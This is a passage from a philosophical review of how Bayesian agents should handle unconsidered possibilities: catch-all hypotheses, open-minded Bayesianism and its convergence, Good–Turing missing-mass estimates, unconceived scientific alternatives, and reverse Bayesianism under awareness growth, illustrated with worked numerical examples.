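Some philosophers doubt that an agent can have any credence in the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two versions, one of which, the objective catch-all, covers every way the world might be that is inconsistent with the possibilities the agent is aware of. They argue that to understand it, she would need some grasp of the set of all possibilities, so that she could subtract the ones she has named. But she can't articulate some members of that set, and the notion of such a set may not even be coherent. They accept that people reason well with abstract propositions such as "some unusual road incident occurs", so their objection is not merely that the catch-all is abstract.

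One could instead include the objective catch-all in the model without supposing that the agent ever thinks about it. A wiser observer would then describe her as implicitly giving it a probability of zero. Steele and Stefánsson think this may suit some purposes, but they want to know how an agent should reason from her own point of view, and her reasoning doesn't include the possibility that the observer has added.

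A subjective catch-all is more modest, because it stands for the possibilities the agent suspects she has left out and may be able to specify later. Steele and Stefánsson use it only for agents who suspect they are unaware of something, and they write it as a column headed "??" in the decision table.

An agent's choices can reveal something about what she expects from this column. In the original moth table, releasing the moth had an expected utility of 56 and carrying on by hand had one of 0. Suppose the conservationist now adds a "??" column with a probability of 0.1, keeps the value of carrying on at 0, and decides against the release. The listed columns contribute 0.9 × 56 = 50.4 to the release's expected utility, so she must expect the release to be worth less than −504 on average in the unlisted cases. Her caution is then consistent with maximising expected utility, though this does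 not show that such a low estimate is reasonable.

### Awareness growth as refinement

De Canson defends the objective catch-all as part of orthodox Bayesianism, which she takes to be the view that credences should be probabilities, that agents should conditionalise, and that the whole possibility space represents what is necessarily true. On this view the space can't expand, since what is necessary does not change.

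Her example is someone who has received a wrapped book. He thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems, and he has never heard of short stories. Orthodox Bayesianism requires an agent who has a credence in a proposition to have one in its negation too. Since he has a credence in "novel or poems", he must also have one in "neither a novel nor poems", which is the catch-all. He needs it even if he never learns about short stories. If he does learn about them, the catch-all splits into "short stories" and a smaller catch-all, while "novel" and "poems" stay as they were. This is a refinement rather than an expansion, because he learns to distinguish possibilities that he had lumped together.

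De Canson considers the usual objection, that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a proposition without knowing its content. She answers that one can know a good deal about a catch-all without being able to list the possibilities it covers. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the book is probably something less ordinary than a novel or a collection of poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may have good reason to expect current ones to fail too. Named hypotheses can also be obscure. Someone with no training in physics may have heard of two candidate theories of fundamental physics and understand neither any better than "some other theory".

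These examples show that a catch-all can have a reasonable prior and that some evidence clearly bears on it, but not that its likelihood is usually precise enough to use. The conservationist may know that most of her past explanations for dead moths were wrong, and so give "something else" a high prior, but still have no idea whether x is nearer to 0.01 or 1. De Canson does not claim that every catch-all is easy to assess, and she suggests exploring imprecise probabilities for them.

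A harder case for de Canson's view is an agent who is convinced that every book is either a novel or a collection of poems, and so sees no other possibility for a catch-all to cover. She replies that he has mistaken a contingent claim for a necessary one, and that orthodox Bayesianism already had trouble with such mistakes because it requires agents to recognise every necessary truth. This is a fair defence against the charge that awareness growth creates a new problem. But it gives no guidance to the agent who has made the mistake, and Steele and Stefánsson want a theory that covers him. In his master's thesis, *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, Romanovskiy (2022) takes an intermediate position. He argues that an agent may include a catch-all if she leaves its prior and likelihood indefinite, but that the arguments for always including one fail.

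### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn build their theory, open-minded Bayesianism, on the premise that the catch-all has no definite numbers. They define a statistical hypothesis as a set of one or more probability functions over the possible evidence, and the catch-all as the set of all such functions that no current theory supplies.

They illustrate the theory with a food inspector who tests restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. This had a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, for a careless one. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, carelessness is now more than three million times as probable as care. But the result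 was so unlikely on either hypothesis that she begins to suspect that her test strips were contaminated, which would have made five positives certain.

The case exposes a weakness in Savage's advice to rely on "something else" being improbable. Suppose the inspector had given "something else" a prior of only 0.001. If its likelihood were 1, its posterior after the five tests would be 0.86. A small prior does little to keep the posterior small when the data are improbable under all the named hypotheses, which is when an agent most needs to know whether she has missed something.

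In what Wenmackers and Romeijn call the vocal version of their theory, the agent writes the catch-all's prior as τ and its likelihood as x, and keeps both symbols in her calculations. Let p₁ and p₂ be the priors of two named hypotheses on the assumption that one of them is true, and let L₁ and L₂ be their likelihoods. The posterior of the first is

(1 − τ)p₁L₁ / [(1 − τ)(p₁L₁ + p₂L₂) + τx].

This has no numerical value, but the ratio of the two posteriors does. It is p₁L₁/p₂L₂, because everything containing τ or x cancels. Leaving τ and x unspecified amounts to representing belief by a set of probability functions, one for each choice of their values. For the conservationist's dead moths, the probability of the bird hypothesis would take every value from just above 0 up to 0.80 across the set.

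In the silent version, the agent drops the symbols and states every probability on the assumption that the truth is among her named hypotheses, without saying how probable that assumption is. This is close to what Lindley recommended and to how statisticians usually work. When a new hypothesis arrives, she chooses a posterior for it and scales down the probabilities of the old ones. She keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses the same, following the rule known as reverse Bayesianism.

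Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer a hybrid. The agent stays silent until someone proposes a new hypothesis. She then decides what prior it should have had, takes that amount from the catch-all, and calculates the posterior from all the evidence so far. If the inspector decides that contaminated strips should have had a prior of 0.01, with the rest divided equally between the two kinds of kitchen, contamination is about 63 times as probable as carelessness. The five tests count in favour of a hypothesis she thought of only after seeing them.

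The philosopher John Earman worried that a catch-all's probability would shrink, leaving later theories with priors too small for them to compete. Wenmackers and Romeijn answer that this can't happen if τ has no definite value. They also accept that their theory determines what the agent should believe only on the supposition that the truth is on her current list. That is enough to compare explanations for the inspector's results, but to decide whether to close the restaurant, the inspector also needs to know how seriously to take the possibility that neither the kitchen nor the strips are to blame.

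### How new hypotheses can prevent convergence

If a standard Bayesian's list includes the true hypothesis, then with probability 1 her forecasts of the next observation approach the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, proved that an open-minded agent has the same guarantee once someone has proposed the truth, provided the number of new hypotheses has a finite limit. They also proved that she can lose this guarantee if false hypotheses keep arriving forever.

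The silent version fails easily. Suppose a coin lands tails 10% of the time and the agent has the correct hypothesis on her list. Every so often, someone proposes a new hypothesis under which the next toss is certain to land tails. Under the silent version, she may give each of these a posterior of 0.2. Whenever she does, her probability for tails is at least 0.2, so it never settles at 0.1.

The hybrid version looks safer if the catch-all has a definite prior, because the agent then has only a limited amount of probability to give to new hypotheses. Suppose the coin is fair, the fair-coin hypothesis is on the list, and the catch-all starts with a prior of 0.1. If the first new hypothesis gets half of this, the second gets half of what remains, and so on, then the tenth gets a prior of only about 0.0001.

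But the people proposing these hypotheses have seen the data, so each new hypothesis can assign a probability of 1 to the exact sequence of heads and tails so far. Suppose each one also gives a 90% chance of heads on the next toss and treats the coin as fair after that. If the tenth hypothesis is proposed 30 tosses after the ninth, those tosses have cut the likelihood of every older hypothesis by a factor of at least 2²⁹, or about 500 million, without reducing the likelihood of the new one. Despite its tiny prior, the new hypothesis is now more than 50,000 times as probable as all the older named hypotheses combined, and the agent expects heads with a probability of almost 0.9.

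The next toss or two will do little to discredit the new hypothesis, but its later forecasts are those of a fair coin, so the agent's forecasts recover. Then, after a long enough wait, an eleventh hypothesis arrives and the same thing happens. Since the procedure works on every possible sequence of tosses, her forecasts are certain never to settle at 0.5. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that this is the opposite of Earman's worry, because the new theories keep getting too much probability.

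The usual proof of convergence fails for the hybrid agent. It relies on the fact that if the true hypothesis has a prior of p, a standard Bayesian assigns any sequence of data at least p times its true probability. The product of her forecasts can therefore fall behind that of the true hypothesis by only a fixed factor, which rules out going wrong forever. The hybrid agent can satisfy this bound after each revision of her list, when she recalculates what the enlarged list would have predicted. But she made her actual forecasts without the new hypotheses, and the product of those forecasts can fall behind without limit.

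### Judging a hypothesis only on later evidence

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the hybrid version by changing how it treats old evidence. When a new hypothesis is proposed, the agent sets its likelihood on the past data equal to the probability that her own successive forecasts gave those data. The past data then neither raise nor lower the hypothesis's probability, so its initial posterior equals its prior on the enlarged list. The agent must still take that prior from a catch-all with a definite, limited amount of probability.

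In the coin example, the tenth hypothesis now enters with a probability of about 0.0001, however well it fits the past. If the catch-all starts with 0.1, all the hypotheses added later can together reduce the weight of the original ones by at most a tenth. The true hypothesis therefore keeps a fixed share in the agent's actual forecasts, and the usual proof works again. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that the agent's forecasts of the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. They conjecture, but do not prove, that her forecasts of the whole future also converge.

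The repair has a drawback in cases like the inspector's. If she adds contaminated strips to her list with a probability of 0.01, the five positive tests do not raise that probability. She would have to order more dishes and get three more positives before she thought contamination more probable than carelessness. This seems too strict for a hypothesis as simple and familiar as contaminated strips, although three more tests are little extra work for protection against hypotheses that someone has tailored to the data.

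Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that real scientists would not keep adding new hypotheses while the current ones were predicting well. Their theory has no rule for when an agent should add one, but they suggest that formally checking the current list against the data could help decide. The guarantee also applies only once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. Until then, the truth lies within the catch-all, and the agent forecasts from the named hypotheses alone and can still become almost certain of a false one.

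## Can the chance of an unlisted possibility be estimated?

A catch-all is of limited use in a decision until the agent has some idea how probable it is. She might estimate this from how often new kinds of thing have turned up before, how often past inquirers overlooked the truth, or how badly her current models fit the data.

### Counting the kinds that appear once

Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared in a sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the best-known estimate of it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Biologists use estimates of the missing mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) explains.

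Suppose the conservationist wants to know which insects live at her release site, since some of them may eat the moth. She traps 200 insects one at a time and sorts them by species. Fourteen species appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next insect belongs to a species she hasn't trapped yet is 14/200, or 0.07.

Any of the 200 insects could have been caught last. The last one is new to her only if no other insect in the sample belongs to its species, which is true of 14 of the 200. If every order was equally likely, the 200th insect had a 7% chance of being new, and the 201st should have almost the same chance.

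If a species makes up a fraction p of the insects, it first appears on the nth catch with probability p(1 − p)^(n−1). It appears exactly once in n catches with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), because its one appearance could be any of the n catches. Summing over all species, the chance of a new species on the nth catch equals the expected number of singletons (species caught once) divided by n. As an estimate for the next catch, the observed number of singletons divided by n is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n, or 0.005 for 200 catches.

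A single sample can still mislead her. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, so with 200 insects a typical error could be as large as 0.055. Smaller samples are less reliable. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) discuss an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared once. The estimate is 3/15, or 0.20, close to the 0.21 that the example assumes for all the meanings that did not appear. But if four meanings had appeared once, the estimate would have been 0.27, and if only two had, it would have been 0.13.

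A small absolute error can also be a large percentage error. An insect species that makes up one in 1,000 of the population has an 82% chance of not appearing among 200 catches. If it is the only missing species and there are no singletons, the estimate is zero when the true value is 0.001. An error of that size hardly matters for an insect survey, but in the original moth decision, a 0.001 chance of damage worth 56,000 would cancel the expected gain of 56.

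*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proved that no method can guarantee an arbitrarily small percentage error for every population, even with unlimited data. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), the Good–Turing estimate does achieve this if the frequencies of rare species fall off in a certain regular way, but that is an assumption about species that have not been caught.

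### Predicting new kinds without naming them

A Bayesian might object that the conservationist can't have a credence about a species she has never heard of. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, traces one answer back to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who modified Laplace's rule of succession in 1838. Suppose she knows of t species and has made N observations, n of them of a particular species. Laplace's rule gives that species a probability of (n + 1)/(N + t) on the next observation. De Morgan added one to the denominator, which leaves a probability of 1/(N + t + 1) for a species she doesn't know of.

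Zabell describes an urn that produces these probabilities. It starts with one black ball and one coloured ball for each known kind, each a different colour. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, or with one of a new colour if the ball drawn was black. If the black ball has a weight of θ instead of 1 and there are no known kinds at the start, then after N draws the chance that the next one gives a new kind is θ/(N + θ).

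The urn shows that De Morgan's probabilities are consistent, but not why anyone should adopt them. To justify adopting them, Zabell draws on work by the mathematician J. F. C. Kingman. Before trapping anything, the conservationist can't think about particular unknown species, but she can think about patterns, such as "the first two insects are alike and the third is different". She can judge this pattern exactly as probable as "the first is different and the last two are alike". A set of credences is partition exchangeable if it assigns equal probability to all patterns with the same group sizes. De Morgan's rule follows from a natural choice of prior over such patterns.

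Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, extends this to an agent who bets on patterns. If her preferences between bets meet certain conditions, her probability of a novelty after N observations must be

(αK + θ)/(N + θ),

where K is the number of kinds so far. The parameter θ reflects how strongly she expected novelty at the start, and α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how much past novelties make her expect more. If the 200 insects belong to 40 species, an agent with α = 0.3 and θ = 2 gives a new species a probability of 14/202, or about 0.07. An agent with α = 0 and θ = 1 gives it 1/201, or about 0.005.

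Both agents are consistent, and Schipper shows how to infer their parameters from their bets. But the parameters are opinions about how novelty arises, so they can be wrong, whereas the Good–Turing estimate at least comes from the sample. Schipper also points out that his agent must believe from the start that new kinds will never stop appearing, which is false of any site with a finite number of species.

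### When the next case is unlike the last

Good–Turing estimates and these prediction rules all assume some form of exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations does not affect their probability. That assumption is reasonable for insects from the same traps in the same month. But if she caught all 200 in July, they provide little evidence about what she would catch in December.

The assumption is much harder to defend for the release itself. She might collect reports of 200 earlier releases of insects against pests and sort them by outcome. If 14 kinds of outcome occurred once each, the formula would again give 0.07. But those releases involved different insects in different countries, and regulators probably learned from the early disasters, so the same outcomes in a different order would not have been equally likely. The estimate would also depend on how finely she sorted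 the outcomes. If she used only "success" and "failure", there would be no singletons and the estimate would be 0. If she counted every difference in detail, all 200 would be singletons and the estimate would be 1. Biologists have conventions for telling species apart, but there are no agreed conventions for classifying ecological surprises.

Schipper thinks that whether cases are similar enough depends on one's perspective. An inventor may rightly consider her discovery unique, while an agency that funds hundreds of laboratories can treat it as one draw among many. He adds that some novelties are so radical that the world is no longer the same afterwards. A record of earlier surprises might give a rough idea of how often to expect such novelties, but the formula is no longer justified because the cases are not exchangeable.

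### Theories that nobody had thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory after eliminating its rivals, when other theories they had not thought of fitted the evidence just as well. One of his cases is Darwin's theory of heredity, in which all parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles that collect in the reproductive cells. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that parents and offspring might be alike because both developed from the same inherited material. He infers that today's fundamental theories probably have unconceived alternatives too, and that scientists should use the current theories for prediction without believing them.

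In *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, Ruhmkorff puts the argument in Bayesian terms. If there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best current one, the catch-all should be about as probable as the best theory, or more so. Suppose the best theory has a credence of 0.4, its only named rival 0.2 and the catch-all 0.4. If scientists refute the rival and learn nothing else, the best theory and the catch-all both rise to 0.5. The best theory can't rise further unless evidence counts against the catch-all, which is hard to establish when the catch-all has no definite likelihood. Discovering one new theory wouldn't help either, since there may be more.

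Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford's history shows only that people are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, not that there are any to notice now. If people often miss alternatives, failing to find one gives little assurance that none exists, but it is not a reason to think there is one. This seems right as far as it goes, and it leaves the probability of the catch-all open. Estimating a rate from history would also require counting the theories that never acquired a serious rival and deciding which of them are comparable with today's.

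Stanford wants to doubt science only where scientists probably can't exhaust the possibilities. But as Ruhmkorff points out, if people are bad at judging when they have considered everything, they can't easily tell which cases these are. The same problem makes it difficult to decide which theories are comparable.

Ruhmkorff thinks evidence against unconceived alternatives could eventually accumulate if a theory remained stable for a very long time, perhaps generations, while well-funded scientists tried hard to replace it. Until then, he tentatively allows scientists to be either optimistic or pessimistic about the catch-all. If he is right, the history of science permits a wide range of estimates.

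In *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives*, Rowbottom argues that the challenge doesn't need a prediction from history. Scientists can compare a theory with the rivals they know, but anyone who concludes that it is probably true must have a reason to think that no serious rival is missing. Rowbottom also argues that scientists may have overlooked the models needed to work out what a theory predicts, as well as other theories. A listed theory could then look worse than its rival only because nobody has yet derived its best predictions. This weakens a conclusion from the dead-moth example, in which birds remained four times as probable as wasps whatever the catch-all's likelihood was. That ratio could still be wrong if we are mistaken about what birds or wasps would do.

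### What a failed search for alternatives shows

*The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) defends the opposite inference. If scientists have searched hard for an alternative to a theory and found none, this can be evidence for the theory, even without new data about its subject. Particle physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism from the 1980s, and strongly expected the Large Hadron Collider to find a Higgs particle, which it did in 2012.

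Their proof concerns whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. They assume that the search for alternatives bears on the theory's adequacy only through the number of alternatives that exist, and that this number is independent of how hard the problem is. They also assume that a larger number never makes either a failed search or the theory's adequacy more likely. If the number affects both probabilities, and the agent is not already certain of the number, a failed search must raise the probability that the theory is adequate. The result holds even if she thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided she isn't sure of it.

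The size of the increase depends on how good the search was. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or several, and its chance of being adequate is 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Its overall chance of being adequate is then 0.6. If scientists would fail to find existing alternatives only 20% of the time, a failed search raises this to 0.80. If they would fail 90% of the time, the chance rises only to about 0.62.

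Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard, and may support this explanation more than it supports the theory. Jellema (2022), in *Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives*, gives a similar pair of cases from criminal investigation. A lazy detective who has a confession and video of the robbery can reasonably assume that no other story is plausible. A diligent detective who has a complicated murder, conflicting witnesses and only one suspect can't assume this, however hard she has tried to think of another explanation. Jellema concludes that a court should not convict if it has good evidence that it is missing a plausible innocent explanation, but he doubts that anyone can express this as a reasonable prior for the catch-all.

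The no-alternatives argument also needs a prior for the number of alternatives. Dawid and colleagues suggest basing it on how similar theories in the same research programme have fared. If many of these made successful predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and there may be few to the new theory as well. Stanford also reasons from the record of past theories, but he uses a different part of it and is more pessimistic. Neither part seems clearly better as a guide to a new theory, so the estimate can depend largely on which one is used.

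### Checking a model against the data

An agent can also look for signs in her own data that her list is missing something. The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that scientists need to criticise a model as well as estimate its parameters, and that they can criticise it by asking how surprising the actual data would be if the model were true. In a posterior predictive check, the agent fits the model, uses it to simulate many new data sets, and calculates a test statistic for each. If the statistic for the real data is far outside the simulated range, the model fails to reproduce that feature of the data.

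The agent who considered only biases of 0.3 and 0.6 for a fair coin could have caught her mistake this way. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, she is practically certain that the bias is 0.6, the closest hypothesis on her list, as expected from Berk's theorem. But if the bias were 0.6, the chance of 500 heads or fewer would be less than one in a billion.

A check works only if its test statistic measures what is wrong with the model. The conservationist treated her 400 releases as independent, but the weather made each batch of four succeed or fail together. She could easily miss this mistake, for example if half the releases succeeded and her model had a single unknown success rate.

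| Test statistic | Typical value in simulated data | Value in real data |
|---|---|---|
| Total successes | About 200 | 200 |
| Batches in which all four releases had the same result | About 12 or 13 | 100 |

The model passes the check on total successes no matter how strongly the weather linked the releases, because she fitted its success rate to that total. It fails the check on batches by a wide margin, but she would count the batches only if it occurred to her that they might matter. And if her records cover only the cactus, no statistic she calculates from them can reveal that the moth also eats native plants.

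A failed check does not give a probability for the catch-all either. The figure of less than one in a billion is the chance of such extreme data if the bias is 0.6, not the chance that her list is complete. To convert one into the other, she would again need the catch-all's likelihood. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), do not attempt this conversion. They see checking as a way to find where a model fails and improve it, and they do not think Bayesian statisticians need to assign probabilities to whole models being true. This is sensible advice for someone who has time to build another model, but the conservationist still wouldn't know how much weight to give "something else" if she had to decide today.

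### Deciding with a number for "something else"

Suppose she accepts 0.07, based on the record of earlier releases, as the chance that her release will have an outcome missing from her table. Then, by the arithmetic used for the "??" column, she should release the moth unless the unlisted outcomes average below about −744.

The estimate has given her a threshold, but she can't use it to work out which side of the threshold she is on. She should not release the moth if the unlisted outcome is damage to native plants worth −1,000, but she should if it is a harmless change in the moth's colouring. The Good–Turing formula would count either outcome as one novelty, and Schipper describes his own approach as a theory of the occurrence of novelties rather than of the novelties themselves. She also can't use the estimate to decide whether to fence off the native plants or what to watch for after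 the release.

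## How should beliefs change when a new possibility comes to mind?

Suppose the conservationist's general worry about "something else" becomes a specific one, that the moth may eat native plants. She has learned nothing new about moths, but she now needs a credence in this possibility, and she may have to change her old credences to make room for it.

Conditionalisation doesn't cover this case, because the conservationist has no old credence in the new possibility to update. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, split the rule into two requirements. The agent becomes certain of what she has learned, and her credences conditional on it stay the same. Both requirements assume a fixed possibility space, whereas awareness growth changes it. The conservationist also has nothing to become certain of, because she has learned only that the moth might eat native plants,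 not that it does.

### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known proposal is from the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), who argue in *Reverse Bayesianism* that when an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the probability ratios among her old possibilities should stay the same. When she conditionalises, she rules out some possibilities and shares their probability among the rest, in proportion to their existing probabilities. Under the reverse rule, she takes probability from the old possibilities in the same proportional way and gives it to the new ones. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about preferences, including the axiom that her ranking of lotteries with known odds does not change as her awareness grows.

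In their model, a state specifies what every available act would lead to, so two acts and two possible consequences give four states. Adding a third consequence expands the possibility space to nine states, five of them new. Adding a third act instead refines the space, splitting each of the four old states in two to make eight. Columbus discovered a new consequence, since he could not have listed finding an unknown continent among the outcomes of his voyage. The invention of option trading gave investors new acts, but the consequences were still gains and losses of money.

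Schipper gives a numerical example of each kind. In the example of expansion, an agent is drawing balls from an urn. She gives red a probability of 1/2, blue 1/4, and a colour she hasn't seen yet 1/4. Then she draws a green ball. She can now give red 1/2, blue 1/4, green 1/16 and any further new colour 3/16. The rule requires only that red stay twice as probable as blue. Here their individual probabilities also stay the same, because green's share came out of "new colour". If she had never allowed for new colours, she would have started with 2/3 for red and 1/3 for blue. Giving green 1/5 would then leave red with 8/15 and blue with 4/15, which is still two to one.

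As an example of refinement, suppose the conservationist had assigned a probability of 2/3 to the moth eating the cactus and 1/3 to it not doing so. When she thinks of the native plants, each possibility splits in two. She might then assign 3/6 to the moth eating both, 1/6 to it eating only the cactus, 1/6 to it eating only the native plants, and 1/6 to it eating neither. The two possibilities in which it eats the cactus still add up to 2/3.

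The rule does not determine these new probabilities. Green could have received any part of the 1/4, and the conservationist could have split her 2/3 in any other way. This can affect what she does. In the original decision, her credences were 0.6 and 0.4, and the release had an expected utility of 56. Suppose her columns described only harmless moths, and she values the release of a harmful one at −1,000 overall. If she gives the harmful moth a probability of 0.05 and scales down her other credences proportionally, the release is worth about 3. At 0.06, it is worth about −7. Both assignments keep the ratio of three to two, so reverse Bayesianism permits both choices.

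The rule is clearly right in some cases. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in a paper also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, describe an urn with 50 black and 50 white marbles, to which someone unexpectedly adds red ones. Drawing black and drawing white remain equally probable however many red marbles are added, because all the old marbles are still there.

### When the new possibility bears on the old ones

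Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule for cases like the urn but deny that it holds in general. In one of their counterexamples, someone is deciding whether to go to a cinema that shows one foreign film a night. She thinks the film will be either a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to her that the language may be easy or difficult to follow. She considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, so she expects easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. She therefore becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

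Suppose she started with a credence of 0.5 in each genre. She now thinks the language is easy with probability 0.8, and that the film is a thriller with probability 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. Her credence in a thriller should then be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and her credence in a comedy 0.38. The ratio of the two was one to one and is now about 1.6 to one. Her awareness has grown by refinement, since every film she had considered must have either easy or difficult language. The rule would therefore fail even if de Canson is right that all awareness growth is refinement.

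A defender could say that the filmgoer already knew what the owner was like and is only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she had most of what she needed for the inference, and that awareness growth supplied the missing link. Another defence divides the change into two steps. Her awareness grows first, with the ratio unchanged, and she then revises her credences in the genres as if she had learned something. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the steps to justify the revision. The defence also makes the rule nearly empty, since one could explain away any change in the ratio by adding a second step.

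They consider a weaker rule called Awareness Rigidity. It requires the agent's new credences, assuming the truth is among her old possibilities, to equal her old credences. Another of their examples shows how this differs from reverse Bayesianism. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You suspect an affair, until someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. Suppose your credence was 0.8 in an affair and 0.2 in a warm friendship, and you now give the party 0.5. If a party would mean that they are only friends, your credence in an affair falls to 0.4 and your credence in friendship rises to 0.6. This changes the ratio between the two, which reverse Bayesianism forbids, but if you assume there is no party, your credences are still 0.8 and 0.2, as Awareness Rigidity requires.

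Awareness Rigidity does not solve the problem in the cinema example, because the old possibilities still cover everything after a refinement, so even this weaker rule requires every old credence to stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether an agent can rationally violate the rule in an expansion. They conclude that reverse Bayesianism holds for a pair of propositions when the new possibility is not evidence for one over the other. That seems right, but the agent has to judge for herself whether it is.

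### The other tenant

In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) argues that no formal restriction of this kind will save the rule. Suppose you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower, and your credence is 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

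If you keep all the old ratios, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. Applying the rule only to propositions that can't both be true doesn't help. The landlord and "a tenant" would have to stay at 0.5 each, and the landlord and Bob would have to stay equal, so Bob would still get all of the tenants' 0.5. It is more natural to keep the landlord and Bob equal and let "a tenant" become more probable.

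Mahtani then gives a coin example with the same structure. You know the coin is fair, and you think the tails side of this kind of coin always shows a lion, so your credences in heads, tails and a lion are all 0.5. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This time, heads and tails should stay equal, and only the lion should lose probability. In the table, the credences after awareness growth are illustrative.

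| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge | Any tenant, or tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either case, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | Not considered | 0.5 |
| The singer, after | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The coin, after | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both cases start with the same credences and add a new possibility in the same place, but they call for different responses. A rule based only on the old credences and the logical relations between propositions will therefore get at least one of them wrong. Mahtani tests a formal version of Steele and Stefánsson's restriction, which preserves the ratio between the credences in any two propositions that are both incompatible with the new possibility. This works for the singer. For the coin, it keeps the credences in heads and the lion equal, so giving Stonehenge 0.1 would reduce heads to 0.45 and raise tails to 0.55. That is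 wrong, because a picture of Stonehenge is no reason to expect a fair coin to favour tails.

Mahtani thinks we also need to consider the agent's earlier attitude to the possibility she had not thought of. If the singer turned out to be another tenant, a first-time visitor to what looks like shared accommodation would be mildly surprised, while a close friend who had often stayed in a small, homely flat would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, but they were already disposed to react differently. Mahtani suggests that these dispositions help to explain what their new credences should be.

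Conditionalisation can explain the change in an agent's beliefs if she effectively had a credence in the possibility all along and new evidence brings it to mind. But then she was never unaware in the sense that causes the problem. When the thought arrives without new evidence, Mahtani offers no complete rule, and she regards such cases as a challenge for Bayesians generally.

### Deciding what the old propositions have become

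Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that Mahtani's cases combine two problems. The agent must first revise her picture of the possibilities, which Roussos calls awareness revision. This includes deciding which propositions in the new picture are the same as propositions in the old one. Only then can she extend her credences to the new picture, which he calls belief extension. A reformulated version of reverse Bayesianism applies at this second stage.

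One could apply this to the singer by asking what "a tenant" stood for before the other tenant came to mind. If it was just another name for Bob, the ratio to preserve is the one between Bob and the landlord. With the coin, "tails" already stood for a whole side, whatever picture was on it, so the ratio to preserve is the one between heads and tails. These identifications do not follow from Roussos's model. He recommends making them conservatively, by keeping any earlier reasoning about the structure of the possibilities that the discovery has not undermined. For instance, learning about Stonehenge does not undermine the reasoning that a fair coin has two equally likely sides.

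This is a good answer to the charge that reverse Bayesianism can't handle Mahtani's examples, although it relies heavily on the agent's judgment about which propositions match. It seems less useful for the cinema example, because "thriller" and "comedy" plainly mean the same thing before and after the filmgoer thinks about language, and the ratio of their probabilities still changes.

### What the arguments for conditionalisation support

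Another approach is to work out what the standard arguments for conditionalisation imply for awareness growth. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew does this with six arguments. They form three pairs, each with one argument about practical benefits and one about the accuracy of credences, or how close they are to the truth. All six support conditionalising on new evidence, but they support different rules for awareness growth.

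One pair of arguments compares plans for updating. A plan to conditionalise has the highest expected value by the agent's present credences. To calculate this, she needs to know which credences each plan would give her in each possibility on her list. She can work this out if the possibilities specify what evidence she will get, but they don't specify what new ideas she will have. She therefore can't calculate the expected value of a plan for responding to new ideas, so these arguments put no limit on how she responds to them. Pettigrew calls this result Anything Goes.

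Another pair rules out plans that are sure to do worse than some alternative, such as plans that expose the agent to a Dutch book. When awareness grows, this requires only that her present credences be a weighted average of those she might come to hold. Suppose she has credence 1/2 that her friend Jan is on the political left. She plans to lower it to 5/12 if she discovers that the left divides into socialists and communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if she discovers that the right divides into social and fiscal conservatives. Neither response makes much sense, but the two new credences average to 1/2, so the plan is allowed. Pettigrew points out that one can justify almost any response in this way by inventing an opposite response to some other discovery.

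The remaining pair requires the agent to adopt whichever new credences are best in expectation, calculated using her old credences. After a refinement, she must therefore keep all her old credences, which Pettigrew calls Conservatism. After an expansion, her old credences no longer cover every possibility, so she can't use them to calculate the expectation, and again any new credences are permitted.

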